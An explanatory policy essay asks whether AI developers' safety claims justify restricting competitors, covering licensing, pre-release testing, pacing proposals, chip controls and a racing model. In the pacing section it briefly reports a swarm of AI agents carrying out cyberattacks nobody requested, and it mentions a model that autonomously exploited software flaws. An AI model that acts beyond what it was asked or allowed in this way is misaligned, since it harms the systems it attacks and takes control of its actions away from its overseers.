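# Do AI companies' claims to develop AI safely justify restricting their competitors?

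## What have leading developers claimed about their ability to build AI safely?

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. They publish safety research, keep some models from the general public, and ask governments to regulate how anyone builds or releases advanced AI. Critics reply that a company may simply be defending its market when it calls its own product dangerous, calls itself careful, and then asks for limits on others.

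The dispute centres on frontier developers, companies that train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier developers. Chinese and European companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral train highly capable models too.

These companies release their models in two ways. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, so the developer can monitor access and withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall it. Outside researchers can freely study and adapt the model, but malicious users can also remove its safeguards. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more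 capable, model, makes this distinction less sharp because a rival can copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights.

AI developers began competing on safety partly because of a dispute inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a core mission, and many of them had reportedly left over OpenAI's direction and safety culture, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. Anthropic then published what Amodei describes as the first safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic is now a large business with a reputation for safety to protect. Its sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points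 to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its share prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand.

### Huang's charge and Amodei's denial

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models, made the criticism bluntly. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, he took a question about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang answered that Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it", too expensive for anyone else to attempt, and powerful enough to put everybody out of work, and therefore thinks only Anthropic should build it. According to Nolan's report, Huang said that developers who want AI to be safe should work publicly and not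 ask others to trust what they do "in a dark room".

Anthropic immediately denied the accusation. A spokesperson said that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI" and pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* carried the same statement. Amodei denied the accusation himself on a podcast of 30 July, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported on 1 August in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. He called the idea that he thinks he is "the only one who can build this safely" and so wants to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

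Huang quoted no statement by Amodei to support the charge that Amodei believes only his company can build AI safely, and Amodei's denial is probably accurate. But Amodei could reject that belief and still think his company builds AI more safely than the others, and he came close to saying so in the same interview. He attributed his departure from OpenAI to a lack of sincerity at rival companies, without naming Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and argued that safety work fails under leaders whose motives are not sincere.

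A developer can make two different claims about safety. The exclusive claim is that only one developer, or a named few, can build advanced AI safely. The weaker, comparative claim is that one developer builds AI more safely than its rivals do. Huang accused Amodei of making the exclusive claim, which Amodei denied.

In reply, an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI "less safe and secure". Regulatory capture is when an industry's influence leads to regulation that serves all or part of that industry at the public's expense. Nvidia was claiming that AI is safer when many people develop it in public than when a few develop it in private. That claim needs evidence as much as Anthropic's claims do, and Nvidia has an interest in it because it gains when more firms buy chips.

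### What OpenAI has claimed

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI alone can build AI safely. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The pledge would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI said it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

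OpenAI's pledge to assist other careful projects suggests that it did not think it was the only developer able to build AI safely. The pledge still involved a comparative judgement, because it covered only careful projects, and OpenAI named no outside body to decide which projects were careful. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capability, on the ground that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". So from the start, the company held that it had to be among the leaders to make the outcome safe.

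OpenAI left its pledge to step aside out of the principles it issued in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). The omission does not cancel the pledge, but OpenAI evidently chose to stop advertising it. The company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

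OpenAI's new principles replace the pledge with statements that are even further from claiming that only OpenAI can build AI safely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," and warned against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* fairly notes that Altman offers the public wide access to AI, but not a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could stay at the centre of the arrangement he describes, but this is an inference about its commercial position, and Altman nowhere asserts that other companies are unfit to build AI.

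### Anthropic's founding argument and the "race to the top"

Anthropic explained why it exists in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), starting from the premise that, so far, "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. The company wrote that the problem might be easy, hard or insoluble, and that if it proved insoluble, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm.

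Anthropic argued that safety research requires building large models. It said that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, it said, and if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models can prove it. Anthropic concluded that the field needed "an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety". It conceded that this work could speed up the deployment of the technology it was meant to make safe. As an example of its restraint, it noted that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

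Anthropic's founding argument implies that it would be more careful than existing institutions, since a new one would hardly have been necessary if they had been careful enough. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak pointed out that Anthropic did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate, or explain why other developers would take notice of the safety work it published.

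Amodei answers the second point with the "race to the top", which he restated in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts good people and customers, and rivals copy it to compete. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He explicitly rejects reading "race to the top" to mean that Anthropic would hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

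Amodei argues that Anthropic's existence lowers total risk across the industry because other developers improve by imitating it. This argument makes sense only if rivals can become safe, so it conflicts with Huang's charge. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic likewise said it hoped other developers would take inspiration from the goals and publish their own.

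Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the careful company leads, because a leader has more influence on its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, induces its rivals to run both races. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the "top" is, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best practices "still woefully inadequate". He also noted a footnote in which Amodei grants that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a company could still be a good influence from second place while accelerating the field less.

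The objection has some force, and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus strengthens it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as telling investors that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it does not get there. He also reads it as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, where pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, however, maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Neither side has measured how much faster rivals moved, or how much safer they became, because of Anthropic. Recruitment anecdotes are weak evidence of the effect on safety and no evidence of the effect on speed.

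The prospectus is also where Anthropic comes closest to claiming publicly that it can handle AI's risks better than other developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads it as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the risks. CNA says it reflects a dominant belief among the company's researchers that AI needs "a safe pair of hands" and that its powers will otherwise be misused, "with China having the edge". These are journalists' characterisations. NDTV Profit attributes a more guarded statement to the filing, that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's own approach cannot fully mitigate.

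This evidence suggests that Anthropic makes the comparative claim, mostly by implication, but not the exclusive claim. Amodei's position on countries does exclude one class of builders outright. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he supports export controls to hold China back. But his stated objection is to authoritarian states building AI first, and it would apply even to a technically careful laboratory in such a state.

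### What a restricted release implies

Developers also make claims about safety by withholding models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

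OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in stages, with 345 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full model about nine months after the first announcement. It had written at the outset that other researchers could reproduce the results, and it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, by the time of its August report OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which had also chosen a staged release.

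OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, but in *GPT-2*, the post that accompanied the final release, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A partner institute had shown, however, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Survey respondents gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final increase in size added little credibility. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about norms, while others thought that replications of the model had made the withholding moot. Altman wrote in 2026 that the fear over GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry". The lack of observed misuse shows that a developer's sincere alarm about its own model can be wrong, though it does not prove that caution was foolish in February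 2019, when nobody knew how the model would be used.

Anthropic had stronger grounds for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, announced that only selected partners would get access, for defensive security work. Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required this restriction. The partner programme, Project Glasswing, favoured organisations whose software many people depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the programme, judged the security risks credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

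Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that block its use for hacking and sensitive biology. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received a version with fewer safeguards. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), noted how quickly Anthropic had moved from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public release. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's explanation in April that it needed time to develop safeguards, but also with commercial pressure to release the model.

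A developer that withholds a model implies that it can recognise a dangerous capability, choose trustworthy users, and tell when safeguards are good enough. This is not a claim that only that developer can build AI safely, and withholding its own model does not restrict competitors. But the same reasoning easily extends to competitors. If a model is too dangerous to offer even through a monitored service, publishing the weights of an equally capable model is worse, so a government that accepts the developer's judgement has a reason to forbid rivals from doing so.

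In the system card, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained but did not claim to be safer than its rivals. A model is "aligned" if it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reported finding oversights late in its own testing and warned that, without further progress, its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. It also said it was "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman AI without stronger mechanisms "across the industry as a whole".

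### From "we are safer" to "restrict the others"

The companies' stated remedy for that alarm is a set of duties on every frontier developer, themselves included, as in the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Proposals in this field include pre-release testing, which means safety tests that a model must pass before release, with an authority able to block it. They also include embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. A rule can bind everyone on paper and still fall much harder on some developers than on others, so it is worth setting out what an argument from one company's safety to restrictions on its competitors would have to establish. It has five premises:

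1. The danger is serious.
2. The claimant handles the danger adequately.
3. Rivals do not, and could not under the same rules.
4. A restriction would stop them.
5. The restriction's costs are smaller than the harm it averts.

The first premise has wide support among the developers, and Willison's reaction to Mythos suggests that at least some outsiders find particular warnings credible. But the GPT-2 case shows that each warning needs to be checked separately.

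A developer's claim to be safer than its competitors is relevant to the second and third premises but establishes neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that developer A's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year and developer B's has a 1 in 100 chance. A's model is ten times safer, but if society will tolerate a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000, both models fail and the argument also applies to A. If society will tolerate 1 in 50, both pass and there is no case against B. Restricting B alone is justified only if the tolerable risk lies between the two figures and B could not get below it by following the same rules as A.

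Anthropic's documents support the second premise only for current models. The company judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview to be low, but doubted that its methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

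Anthropic's position departs from the argument for restriction at the third premise. The race to the top relies on imitation, so it assumes that rivals can adopt the same practices. If they can, a common rule would achieve what excluding them is supposed to achieve. The exclusive claim would support the premise, but the companies disavow it. The premise is more plausible when applied to a method of release than to a company. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot afterwards monitor users or withdraw access, however conscientious its staff, so it cannot comply with a rule that requires either.

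The last two premises go together. Let *H* be the size of the harm, Δ*p* the amount by which a restriction lowers its probability, and *C* the restriction's total downsides, including lost competition, lost outside research and more power in fewer hands. The restriction is worth having only if Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Warnings of catastrophe are about *H*. The fourth premise is about Δ*p*, and five groups rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. A law covers more developers than one company's decision to withhold a model, but if a developer outside the law's jurisdiction builds the same model a few months later, Δ*p* may be close to zero while the downsides in *C* remain.

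## Which restrictions have been proposed, and whom would each one bind?

Some proposed restrictions set a condition that every developer must meet, such as passing a safety test. Others exclude a group of developers, however careful they are. Supporters of exclusion have more to prove, because only they must show that rivals could not be safe under the same rules. AI companies have mostly proposed conditions for their own industry. Exclusion appears mainly in Anthropic's policy towards China and in developers' contracts with their customers.

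### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman put licensing on the political agenda on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He suggested a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a developer that broke safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. His own company, OpenAI, would have needed a licence, and he told the senators that companies like his should carry more of the burden than start-ups and open-source projects.

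In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The scheme would set safety standards, require developers to register and report to the government, and enforce compliance, possibly by licensing frontier models.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an agency's permission to proceed. A slow agency can therefore keep a newcomer out without finding anything unsafe, while companies that already hold licences carry on. Most 2026 proposals instead require tests and let an authority block a model that fails, although a long queue for testing could have much the same effect.

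### Pre-release testing, June 2026

Before Anthropic asked for a power to block models, it spent several years mainly supporting transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws changed this, and that biological risks may soon follow.

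Amodei's June 2026 proposal is modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each frontier model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would confine this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he was asking President Trump to go beyond the president's recent executive order on AI and make testing mandatory.

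The size limits appear in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the legislative framework that the company published with the essay. The rules would cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and its developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit.

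These limits cover Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, but not university laboratories or most start-ups. Anthropic also proposes fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so the largest companies would risk the largest fines.

Exempting small developers makes the rules less protective. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a distilled model could stay under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and still be nearly as capable as models above it. A developer with modest revenue and a research budget below $1 billion would be exempt however capable its model was.

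Open-weight developers would face the same test as other developers but might find it harder to pass, because they could not offer to monitor users as a safeguard and the government could not reverse the release. A company could avoid this disadvantage by keeping its model closed.

In September, OpenAI urged Congress to pass similar legislation, which would set mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The rules would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

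### Pacing, September and November 2026

In June, Amodei wrote that AI might one day need stricter rules than aircraft do. By September he wanted developers to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

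His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify its safety commitments.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

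Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The other two steps depend on agreement. The signatories of a July letter had been more tentative about such an agreement, writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

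Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That appeals to the leading companies but may be a problem for those behind them. A limit on every developer's rate of progress would preserve the leaders' advantage, but the others could catch up if the limit applied only to models that advance the frontier.

On 30 November Amodei published what Amodei himself calls "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", with five principles. They would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which describes them as follows:

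1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as for general release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party that the government authorises, tests and audits models. Authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
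3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers admit them, as in the September plan.
4. **A waiting period.** Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards are too weak for its level of capability.

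The June framework concerned deployment. The November principles also cover training and internal use. They would burden the leading companies more than a release test would, because a developer can gain a great deal from using a model internally before release. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a company's lead if its rivals did not have to wait too.

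Anthropic has begun with a milder version for itself. It will wait 14 days, while Amodei is asking the law to impose a delay four to six times as long, a difference also noted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News reports that the trial covers only models that raise the highest level of capability, and that Anthropic may use a model for safety and security research during the wait if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The shorter wait is consistent with Amodei's argument, since a company that waits falls behind only if its rivals don't wait too, but Anthropic has not yet shown that it can work under the rule it proposes.

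Two other details also make the November principles less attractive to large companies seeking protection. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause. Such companies would probably prefer a single national standard that no state could exceed, and immunity for those that met it.

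However, the principles may bind companies less than they appear to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or even for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. He adds that the major developers already test their models before release, and that legally requiring these tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences.

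Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would favour no developer, because no safety record would earn an exemption.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want a limit even for well-aligned systems, because people might be unable to control something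 far beyond their understanding.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A developer would mostly have to show that people can still monitor the model to pass the first threshold. OpenAI says it will publish its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

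The limit would bind whichever company reached a threshold first, quite possibly OpenAI, and would not affect its rivals until they reached the same level. But Altman and Brockman, who call for shared industry standards, do not say who would enforce them, and Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost". A common rule would keep rivals from gaining an advantage when OpenAI, or any other company, is careful.

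### Chips, distillation and Kimi K3

For China, Amodei instead supports export controls, which forbid companies to sell advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to buyers in certain countries. These controls legally bind sellers such as Nvidia, but they are meant to restrict Chinese developers. Amodei argues that more computing power yields more capable models and that China can make few advanced chips itself. He concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

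In November Amodei supported three bills to tighten export controls, which Mowshowitz identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Business Times reported that lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add them to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year, and that one proposal would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. InfoCom's Greek-language report on the essay (2026) says Amodei also wants to stop users in China from reaching data centres remotely, since a developer can rent computing power without importing a chip.

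These measures exclude developers by country, no matter how careful those developers are. Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Even under this plan, a laboratory's access would depend on its government rather than its own safety record.

Distillation weakens chip controls. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would ordinarily allow. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with American developers.

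The reply followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered acting against open-source models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

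Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed, while Anthropic did not sign. Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its closed-model business.

Amodei answered that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, because such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret. A ban would not stop terrorists or criminals either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded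 that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said "that has never been my goal".

Whatever Amodei's motives, the concession makes the proposed ban hard to defend on safety grounds. By his account, the ban would barely reduce the chance of either disaster he fears, while American businesses would lose access to cheap models and his company would gain.

He proposed three other measures in its place:

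- **Chip controls.** Governments should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling.
- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- **Safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, should pass mandatory tests before release.

Anthropic would also have to meet the testing requirement. In his reply, Amodei leaves it to the tests to determine whether open-weight models carry extra risk, and he rejects the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. An American rule could keep a model that failed the tests off the American market, but people elsewhere could still download it.

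Amodei's two other measures would protect Anthropic from some competition, even though he rejects a ban. Chip controls hold back Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation would close off a cheap way for rivals to catch up. His security argument for these measures is much better than the argument for the ban, because they affect what Chinese developers can build, not just what American firms can use. But a developer who uses distillation is not necessarily careless, and a distilled model with good safeguards may be no more dangerous than an equally capable model built another way.

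### Contracts and refusals of access

Companies also restrict competitors through their own contracts. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. These clauses contain no safety condition, so they apply even to a rival with a flawless safety record. They are best understood as ordinary commercial protection, since a competitor could otherwise get, for a subscription fee, some of what the developer spent heavily to create.

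Anthropic enforced its terms of service against another frontier developer in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to WIRED. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which limited the harm the commercial dispute could do to safety research.

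A month later Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies majority-owned from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Its main reason was national security, because authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data and help intelligence services. It also gave a competitive reason, that such companies could distill its models to improve their own and compete with American and allied firms.

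Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 was different because the company gave only a safety reason and applied the limit to the general public as well as to competitors.

### The US access order of June 2026

Two months after that decision, the US government restricted Anthropic's own models with an order that cut foreign nationals off from the newest ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and then restored access. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

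Fortune describes the administration as restricting and releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Amodei had instead asked for a blocking power that depends on outside testing and includes protections against arbitrary decisions. The order shows that a company that warns about its technology cannot choose which restrictions follow. Anthropic had given such warnings and was the first to lose business. This is only one episode, though, and Anthropic lost several weeks of sales but kept its place in the market. American export controls also do not cover models trained abroad, so foreign customers could turn to non-American developers in the meantime.

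### The proposals compared

In the table, a "condition" lets a developer keep competing if it meets a requirement, while an "exclusion" shuts the developer out regardless of its safety practices.

| Proposal | Proposer | Whom it binds | Whom it exempts | Does it bind the proposer? | Condition or exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Altman | Developers above a capability threshold | Developers below it | Yes | Condition, though slow licensing could exclude newcomers |
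| Pre-release testing, June 2026 | Amodei and Anthropic | Large companies with models above 10²⁵ operations | Smaller companies and smaller models | Yes | Condition |
| National safety rules, September 2026 | OpenAI | Developers of models with specified capabilities | Developers of less capable models | Yes | Condition |
| Three-step pacing plan, September 2026 | Amodei | Frontier developers, at first in democracies | Developers behind the frontier | Yes, but so far only to admit evaluators | Condition |
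| Five principles, November 2026 | Amodei | Companies at or near the frontier | Companies well behind it | Yes | Condition |
| Limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Developers that reach a capability threshold | Developers below it | Yes, if the industry adopts it | Condition, with no named enforcer |
| Ban on superintelligence | Casar and Sanders | Every developer of superintelligent AI | Developers of less capable AI | Not applicable | Neither; it bans the technology for all |
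| Tighter chip export controls | Amodei; bills in Congress | Sellers of chips and equipment; in effect, Chinese developers | Developers in the US and allied countries | No | Exclusion by country |
| Action against distillation | Amodei | Developers that distil others' models on an industrial scale | Developers that train without doing so | In principle | Condition on method, which mainly affects rivals that are behind |
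| Ban on business use of Chinese open-weight models | Some US officials, reportedly; Amodei opposes it | US companies that would use the models | Users outside US business | No | Exclusion of Chinese rivals from the US business market |
| Contract terms against building competing models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their customers | Customers that do not compete with them | No | Exclusion from use of the model |
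| Access order, June 2026 | US government | Anthropic and its foreign users | Developers of models trained abroad | No | Exclusion of users, not of rivals |

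## Would fewer developers make AI safer?

One argument for excluding some developers is that every extra developer adds to the danger, either by making the others hurry or by being one more place where something can go wrong. If that is true, a government might reasonably keep the number small without knowing which developers are safest, and even if none is unusually careful. Economists and philosophers have modelled both effects, and their models support exclusion only under particular conditions.

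### How a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

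A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a victory unsafe. Halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. The risk also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

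Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety at Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a smaller lead means less safety. Two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 take no risk when capabilities are unknown, but run a risk of about 42% when they are public.

However, adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. With μ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

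Today's developers can test one another's released systems, so the version with public capabilities is probably closest to the real industry. In that version, the leader's caution depends only on how close the second team is, so removing a lower-ranked team makes no difference unless it was likely to catch up. The model therefore gives little reason to shut out small entrants, although a costly rule is most likely to exclude them. It gives a much better reason to shut out the leader's closest rival, but none of the proposals for the American industry would do that.

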